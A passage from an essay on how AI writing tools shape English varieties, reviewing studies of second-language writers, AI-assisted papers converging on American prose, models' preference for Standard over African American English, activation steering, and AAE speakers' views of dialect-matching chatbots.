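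The counts combine text by people with text by chatbots, so they reflect what readers now encounter and what crawlers collect for the next corpus, but they don't show that people have changed how they write. The Oxford comma is a small example of the American default. American book publishers generally require it and most British newspapers leave it out, so more Oxford commas online make the web's punctuation slightly closer to that of American books.

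### What second-language writers gain

Many people use these tools for their default register. Researchers who write in a second language spend more time on their papers, often pay for editing, and risk reviewers' prejudice against their English. A chatbot can do much of an editor's work for little or nothing.

The best evidence that such help benefits its users is an experiment from before ChatGPT. For *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) studied 480,948 people who joined an online job market in the summer of 2021. A randomly chosen half got a writing checker that suggested corrections to spelling, grammar and style as they wrote their profiles. Among those whose profiles the site approved, the checker raised the chance of finding work in the first month by 8%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. Employers rated the two groups'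 work almost identically, at 8.84 out of 10, so the errors had apparently kept some people from getting jobs they could do well.

More than 80% of these jobseekers were outside the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, the four countries that the researchers counted as English-speaking. The checker improved their spelling more than it improved other people's, but it did not clearly help them more in getting hired:

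| Jobseekers | Found work without the checker | Found work with it |
|---|---|---|
| In the four English-speaking countries | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| Elsewhere | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Both groups benefited, and the gap between them stayed about the same. Much of that gap may be unrelated to English, since employers may also care about time zones or prefer workers from their own country.

In science, second-language writers seem to have taken up chatbots more readily than native speakers. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) states its main finding in its title, and *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) found that papers written with LLM help more often had first authors in countries where English is not the main language.

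They may also gain more from it. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, compared researchers' output before and after the first paper in which a detector found signs of AI. Depending on the archive, output rose by 43–89% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and by 24–46% for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. These figures probably overstate the tools' effect. A researcher in a productive period posts more papers, which gives the detector more chances to flag one, so some of the rise could have happened without AI.

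Kwon and Yang (2025), in *Large Language Models in Academia*, reached the opposite conclusion about who benefits. They followed 4,582 computer scientists at leading American universities and found that the tools had widened the gap in publications between native and nonnative speakers. Both results could be right. A nonnative speaker working at one of these universities probably writes English well already and has colleagues who can check a draft, while a researcher in Asia working only with compatriots may have had neither advantage.

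### Whether the help reinforces the penalty

Scientific papers that benefit from AI also move towards American prose. In *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025) examined 5.65 million papers from 2021 to 2024 with authors in non-English-speaking countries. They treated a paper as AI-assisted if its title or abstract contained a word whose frequency had at least quadrupled in its field, then measured the paper's similarity to American papers in the same field and year. AI-assisted papers had moved closer to the American ones by 0.15% in 2023 and 0.4% in 2024, relative to other papers in the same journals.

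The shift was small, roughly a tenth of the normal variation between papers. It was largest among teams from a single country whose language is distant from English, and in less prestigious journals. These writers probably had the most difficulty finding help with English. The study had no British benchmark, so the papers may have moved towards edited scientific English in general rather than its American form.

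Filimonovic and colleagues leave open whether this is inclusion or deeper dependence on a single standard. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) suggests it could be both, because tools that help people meet a norm can also strengthen that norm as a test of legitimate science. If nearly every submission arrives in polished English, reviewers may judge the few unpolished ones more harshly. People who lack access to a good chatbot, or prefer not to use one, would then be worse off than before.

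Polished prose may also become less of an advantage. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI use, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. They warn that editors who can no longer rely on prose to judge papers may turn to an author's reputation and institution. That would hurt many of the researchers whom chatbots had helped with their writing.

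Readers can also penalize writing because they suspect a chatbot wrote it. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) showed Americans press releases attributed to fictional freelancers and asked how likely they would be to hire the writer. People had written all the texts, though the researchers had made half of them wordier to arouse suspicion. Participants who were sure a person wrote the text rated their likelihood of hiring at about 75 out of 100, compared with about 40 for those who were sure AI wrote it. Some may have concluded that AI wrote a text because they disliked it, so suspicion may not account for the whole difference.

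In one of the experiments, 42.0% of participants suspected freelancers with East Asian names and photographs of using AI, compared with 35.1% for those presented as white Americans. The difference was no longer statistically significant once Kadoma and colleagues controlled for the text's style, and hiring ratings did not differ clearly between the groups. This is only weak evidence that people suspect foreigners more. But even an equal penalty for suspected AI use would affect second-language writers more if they use these tools more, and detectors that misjudge nonnative writing could add to that effect.

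Using the tool can still make sense for an individual applicant, because the employer's preferences will not change before the deadline. The evidence that the tools help applicants is considerably better than the evidence that they make readers less tolerant of unpolished English, which none of these studies measured directly. Researchers could measure it by sending reviewers the same paper in polished and unpolished English every few years. If the gap in scores grew as AI writing became more common, the tools would be putting people who don't use them at a greater disadvantage.

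## Attempts to make models write in other dialects

AI tools could help people write in more than one kind of English. Developers can get another variety from a model by asking for it in the prompt, training the model further on examples, adding text by its speakers to the training data, or changing the model's internal activity while it writes. Most research on these methods concerns African American English (AAE).

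### Prompts, examples and community text

Prompting is the cheapest method and the only one available to ordinary users. It can get a model to write a lot of African American English (AAE), as it did with OLMo 2, but the result may be a caricature, like some of GPT-4's imitations of its users.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a chosen set of examples, changes what a model writes by default. LoRA ("low-rank adaptation") reduces the computation needed by training a small number of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. Fine-tuning also had side effects in two studies. SAE scores fell in Painter and colleagues' models, and some of the gaps in judgment that Kondapally and colleagues wanted to close grew wider.

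Adding natural AAE to the pretraining data would give a model better examples, but there is little of it to add. One public source is the Corpus of Regional African American Language, a collection of recorded interviews. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, counted about 6.5 million characters, or a little over a million words, in 272 of its interviews. C4 contains 156 billion tokens, so adding every interview would barely change AAE's share. A collection of this size is more useful for fine-tuning.

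### How six models continue AAE tweets

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, which gave six models the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes", also tried to change what the models preferred. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash translate about 17,500 AAE tweets into SAE. They then split both versions of each tweet near the middle and tested which ending each model favoured after each opening.

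When the researchers measured probabilities, the SAE ending was more predictable for all six models, even after an AAE opening. But when they asked the models to pick the better ending after an AAE opening, Phi-3, Phi-4, Mistral and Llama chose SAE more often than AAE, DeepSeek was evenly split, and Gemma chose AAE 63% of the time.

The researchers also had the models label whole tweets as positive, negative or neutral. A label might change because the translation had altered the meaning, so they translated the SAE versions back into AAE and kept only tweets for which the model gave both AAE versions the same label. Among these tweets, Gemma gave the SAE version a different label 13% of the time, and Llama did so 48% of the time. Llama's labels were unstable in general, and often differed between the two AAE versions of a tweet.

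To find out which features trigger the preference for SAE, the researchers scored each pair of tweets:

score = log [P(SAE ending | SAE opening) / P(AAE ending | SAE opening)] + log [P(SAE ending | AAE opening) / P(AAE ending | AAE opening)]

A model that favoured each variety equally strongly after an opening in that variety would score 0, and a positive score means an overall preference for SAE. In every model, the average score was highest for tweets with features of sentence structure, above all negative concord. Tweets with "done" before a verb ("she done finished") also scored fairly high. Habitual "be" and forms such as "finna" had smaller effects. In Hofmann and colleagues' experiments, habitual "be" evoked the stereotypes more strongly than "finna" did, so the features that a model is less likely to generate may differ from those that evoke stereotypes about the writer.

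The ranking of features is tentative because the researchers compared different tweets rather than the same tweet with and without each feature. The score is also a sum over all the words in an ending, so longer endings can score higher.

The SAE endings had another advantage, since a language model wrote them and such text tends to be easy for models to predict. Gemini also changed more than the dialect. It rewrote the end of one tweet about a phone from "it Would Hang Upp" to "it will hang up", and it removed the swearing from another. Some of the measured preference is therefore for clean spelling and a more formal register. Running ordinary SAE tweets through the same process would show how much.

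### Steering step by step

A language model processes text in a series of layers. In each layer, a long list of numbers called a *hidden state* represents each token, and the next layer works from it. *Activation steering* adds a fixed list of numbers to the hidden states while the model runs, without changing its parameters. The researchers did this in four steps:

1. They gave each model 7,000 pairs of matching openings. In every layer, they subtracted the hidden state at the end of the SAE opening from the one at the end of the AAE opening. They averaged these differences and scaled the result to a length of 1, which gave them a *dialect direction* for that layer.
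2. They looked for the layers that matter most. Using 1,200 other tweets, they added random noise to the numbers that represent the AAE features as they enter the model. They then restored the undisturbed hidden state in one layer at a time and measured how far this moved the model towards the AAE ending. They kept the four layers with the largest effect and gave each a weight in proportion to its effect.
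3. They tried several strengths on 1,000 further pairs and chose one for each model that reduced the preference for SAE without doing much harm to its SAE.
4. While the model ran, they changed the hidden state of every token in the four layers:

h′ = h + β · w · v

Here h is the hidden state, v is the layer's dialect direction, w is its weight and β is the chosen strength. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but suppose that one had only two and the average difference between AAE and SAE was (3, −4). This difference has length 5, and dividing by it gives a v of (0.6, −0.8). With β at 0.8 and w at 0.5, the program adds (0.24, −0.32), so a hidden state of (1, 2) becomes (1.24, 1.68).

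### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

The researchers compared the methods on 2,000 pairs of tweets that they had not used for anything else. The table shows how often each model chose the AAE ending after an AAE opening.

| Model | Unchanged | Instruction | Four examples in the prompt | LoRA | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 41.5% | 44.8% | 45.1% | 58.3% |
| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 38.6% | 42.5% | 42.7% | 56.9% |
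| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5% | 33.9% | 36.3% | 41.6% | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 43.8% | 48.7% | 51.6% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42.9% | 44.4% | 48.4% | 51.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3% | 44.5% | 48.1% | 53.7% | 65.4% |

Steering had the largest effect on every model, and it reduced how often models chose SAE endings after SAE openings by no more than 3 points. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. Stronger steering did more damage, and at full strength Phi-4 chose the SAE ending after an SAE opening only 68% of the time, down from 89%.

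The comparison with prompting is not quite fair, because the prompt gave models no reason to match the dialect. It told them to treat AAE and SAE as equivalent and judge by meaning "rather than dialect-specific wording". A separate test came closer to a direct request by asking for the most stylistically consistent ending. This raised the choice of AAE by about 6 points for Mistral and 7 for Phi-3, but lowered it for Phi-4 and Gemma. The comparison did not include a plain instruction to continue in the writer's own dialect.

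Gemma's figures are also puzzling. Without steering, it chose the AAE ending 63% of the time in the original audit but only 43% of the time in the steering test. The paper warns that the two tests used different tweets, but random samples of this size should differ by only a few points. After steering, Gemma scored 61%, slightly below its unsteered score in the audit.

Choosing between two endings is easier than writing one, so the researchers also had the models continue 200 AAE openings. Three native speakers judged the continuations without knowing which came from a steered model. They rated the steered version as the better match for the dialect in 73.0% of judgments and the unsteered version in 9.8%. The judges were members of the research team, so independent speakers should repeat the test.

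They also said that the AAE sounded exaggerated in 35.2% of the unsteered versions and 5.1% of the steered ones. So when these models write freely, they evidently sometimes attempt AAE and do it badly, rather than simply switching to SAE. A test with two ready-made endings cannot detect this problem.

Steering requires access to a model's hidden states, so anyone can do it with an open model, but only OpenAI could do it with ChatGPT. The steering direction comes from tweets, so it probably contains some informality and loose spelling along with the grammar. Steering a model while it drafts a eulogy or a sermon in AAE would test whether the grammar can be separated from the informal style.

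### What models write when asked for AAE

To study the AAE that models produce when prompted, Dunlap and McCoy had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 27B each write many tweets in AAE and 1,000 life stories in the style of the recorded interviews. They used a program to count seven grammatical features in the models' texts and in real tweets and interviews. The table shows how often the five most common features appeared in the tweets, per 10,000 sentences.

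| Feature | People | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't" | 242 | 116 | 881 | 202 |
| Negative concord | 250 | 205 | 267 | 72 |
| Missing "is" or "are" | 255 | 255 | 254 | 98 |
| Habitual "be" | 44 | 88 | 4 | 36 |
| "Done" ("I done lost my wallet") | 14 | 3 | 66 | 13 |

Each model distorts the dialect differently. Llama used "ain't" more than three times as often as people did and almost never used habitual "be". GPT-4o mini used habitual "be" twice as often as people did and "ain't" half as often. All three models underused double comparatives ("more happier") and double modals ("might can"), but these are rare in people's tweets too.

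The counts for the missing "is" are the least reliable. The detector was right about 96% of sentences in a hand-checked sample. At that rate, it would make about 400 errors in 10,000 sentences, which is more than the number of cases it found in people's tweets. In the human interviews, the words it most often identified as subjects with a missing "is" include "me" and "him", which are unlikely subjects in any variety of English.

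In the life stories, all three models underused negative concord and habitual "be". The published prompt may partly explain this, because it contained instructions to be an African American man or woman from a particular city and to speak naturally, but did not mention AAE. Many African Americans would tell a researcher their life story in something close to SAE.

The content of the stories was often stereotyped. Dunlap and McCoy read ten from each model and found recurring accounts of absent fathers, poverty, gangs, and escape through basketball or the army. In some, the speaker also expressed pride in Black history or described mentoring young people. The prompt named the speaker's race, so the stereotypes may come more from that label than from the dialect. Dunlap and McCoy also did not count how often the real interviewees talked about hardship.

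They describe the tone of this stereotyped material as extremely positive, but in their figures only GPT-4o mini's text is clearly more positive than the human texts. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average sentence scored 0.135 in the human texts, 0.146 for Gemma, 0.160 for Llama and 0.260 for GPT-4o mini. Chatbots are often cheerful whatever the subject, and the study has no matching life stories by white speakers, so it cannot link GPT-4o mini's tone to AAE.

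### Whether AAE speakers want it

A model may write AAE well and still annoy people who speak it. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of chatbots in 100 conversations from students who grew up with AAE and still used it often. The topics included health care, shopping and companionship. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 rewrote the chatbot's side in light, medium or heavy AAE. Twelve students rated the written versions on five-point scales for qualities such as warmth, trustworthiness and fitness for the role.

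The SAE chatbot had the best average on every quality, with particularly large leads on trustworthiness and fitness for the role. Heavy AAE did worst. It contained more than three changes per turn to show pronunciation, which the researchers suspect made it seem exaggerated. The models were supposed to sound like a middle-aged African American woman, but some students said most of them sounded like a young man.

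The result was different when eight students rated spoken versions. They rated a chatbot with an African American voice and SAE wording above one with a standard American voice on every conversational quality. The African American voice with light AAE also beat the standard voice on warmth, similarity to the listener and willingness to use the chatbot, but the version with SAE wording did best overall. These students apparently liked a chatbot that sounded African American but not one that wrote in dialect. *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (2024) cites a similar finding from an earlier study of therapy chatbots, in which African American participants had the strongest preference of any group for a chatbot that shared their racial identity.

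The results of a much larger experiment also favoured SAE. For *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) recruited 498 Black Americans who said they used AAE. The participants watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. For one video they could accept suggestions from an assistant that used SAE, and for the other from one that used AAE. The analysis includes only the 399 people who recognized the AAE as AAE.

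Participants accepted more suggestions from the SAE assistant (0.12 standard deviations), trusted it more (0.19), were more satisfied with it (0.20) and found it less frustrating (0.21), but these effects were all small. Their preference for the SAE assistant was clearer when they chose between the two directly (0.44). The assistants did not differ clearly in how much they felt like a real presence.

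Participants explained their preferences in comments. The most common theme for the SAE assistant was ease of understanding, which appeared in 15.6% of comments. About 9% said that the AAE assistant resonated with them, and one person thought it sounded "more fun to interact with". Others found it mocking or disliked the idea of non-Black programmers making a machine talk this way. One said it seemed not to know "proper English", which suggests that standard language ideology influences some of the preference for SAE, but that ideology can't explain why some people who use AAE proudly don't want it from software.

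Neither study tested a chatbot that replies in AAE to a user who writes in AAE. In Finch and colleagues' conversations, only the chatbot's turns were rewritten, so an AAE chatbot was answering someone who used SAE. Basoah and colleagues also wrote their questions in SAE. It is strange for a health adviser to use dialect unprompted, but it might not be in reply to an AAE message. The suggestions in the larger study also left out the answer, so people were reacting to friendly phrases that GPT-4 had translated. Both experiments are good evidence against adding AAE to a chatbot for Black users in general, but weaker evidence against using it with someone who has just written in it.

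For a smaller study, *Should AI Mimic People?* (Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), researchers interviewed 13 Black Americans and observed them using ChatGPT and the writing tools in Google Docs. Participants found it hurtful when the tools corrected common names and AAE expressions they didn't recognize. They were also uneasy when a tool tried to write in AAE, because it seemed to be making assumptions about them. Many still valued the tools for making their writing look more professional. All 13 were under 45 and ten had at least a bachelor's degree, so older and less educated speakers may feel differently.

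### Aisha and models built on Black sources

A chatbot can serve Black users better without changing its dialect. Onyx Impact launched the chatbot Aisha in June 2026. Diallo's *Aisha* (2026) describes it as trained on Black sources to counter biases in other models, and AFRO American Newspapers' *Introducing Aisha* (2026) emphasizes culturally aware information and reliable sourcing. Both summaries describe a change in content and don't mention African American English.

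Training on Black sources would not necessarily change the dialect a chatbot writes in, since Black newspapers, histories and scholarship are mostly in edited standard English. Aisha might therefore avoid the discomfort that participants felt at imitated AAE. Researchers could separately use existing benchmarks to test whether Aisha understands AAE questions better than other chatbots do.

### What a chatbot should do

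Smith and colleagues argue that the big commercial chatbots have no clearly right choice between SAE and AAE. If they always answer in SAE, they reinforce the belief that it is the correct way to write. If they answer in AAE, they may stereotype its speakers or appropriate their language. If developers block AAE altogether, its speakers cannot fully use the chatbots in their own dialect.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* supports matching the user's dialect, and counts it as a success when a model continues an AAE opening in AAE. The argument for matching is strongest for tools that continue or edit a person's own text. If someone writes half a message in AAE and autocomplete finishes it in SAE, the tool has replaced part of the writer's voice. The argument is weaker for replies, because a reply comes from someone else. A white pharmacist who switched to AAE for a Black customer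 would probably cause offence. As Smith and colleagues point out, people often use a nonstandard variety to show that they belong to a group, and it is unclear what group a chatbot could belong to. Matching also depends on recognizing the user's variety, which the models in Oh and colleagues' tests often failed to do.

Another position is that a chatbot should understand every variety but answer in the standard unless the user asks for something else. Users seem to come closest to this view. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) asked people whether a speaking avatar should always use mainstream English, always use AAE, follow a setting they could change, or match their speech automatically. According to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, Black users want to choose when a model uses AAE. This policy would fix the most practical harm. The shopper who asked Rufus about a jacket needed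 washing instructions, and an answer in SAE would have served them nearly as well. The main objection is that SAE stays the default, and many people never change a setting. The choice also would not help much if the model's AAE is a caricature.

Smith and colleagues would prefer communities of speakers to develop models for themselves. Members can judge what sounds natural, decide which uses are acceptable, and share in any profit. Smith and colleagues want to avoid appropriation such as that of a "Gen Z" add-on for ChatGPT, which often produces AAE and relabels it as youth slang. They also warn that models fluent in AAE would help outsiders pose as Black people online, as Russian bots have done. Companies face similar objections when they imitate more than language. *Critics Call Nuance Labs' AI Avatar 'Emma' Digital Blackface* (Hill, 2026) reports a backlash against an avatar with the appearance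 and mannerisms of a Black woman.

However, members of a community disagree with each other, and a small organization may struggle to match the models that most people already use. Smith and colleagues accept that the large developers must also serve speakers of other varieties better. So even if AAE generation is left to its speakers, OpenAI's and Google's models still need to understand AAE.

The case for one shared standard is that people everywhere can read it. A user may forward a chatbot's answer to a landlord in another country, or compare it with a leaflet, and developers can check one variety for errors more easily than twenty. Smith and colleagues don't name anyone who holds this position, but they note that many American teachers see SAE as a way to unify a class. Many participants in Basoah and colleagues' study also praised SAE for its clarity. Smith and colleagues reply that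 putting SAE first in schools has harmed Black students' achievement and sense of themselves, and that chatbots could do similar harm on a larger scale. Their concern is reasonable, but the effect of chatbots may be smaller because schools grade their students' English and chatbots usually don't.

Clarity is a reason for a chatbot to write in SAE, but the chatbot still has to understand users who write in other dialects. A patient who writes "my chest be hurting" is describing recurring pain. A chatbot that reads this as a single pain could give the wrong advice, even if it replies in clear SAE.
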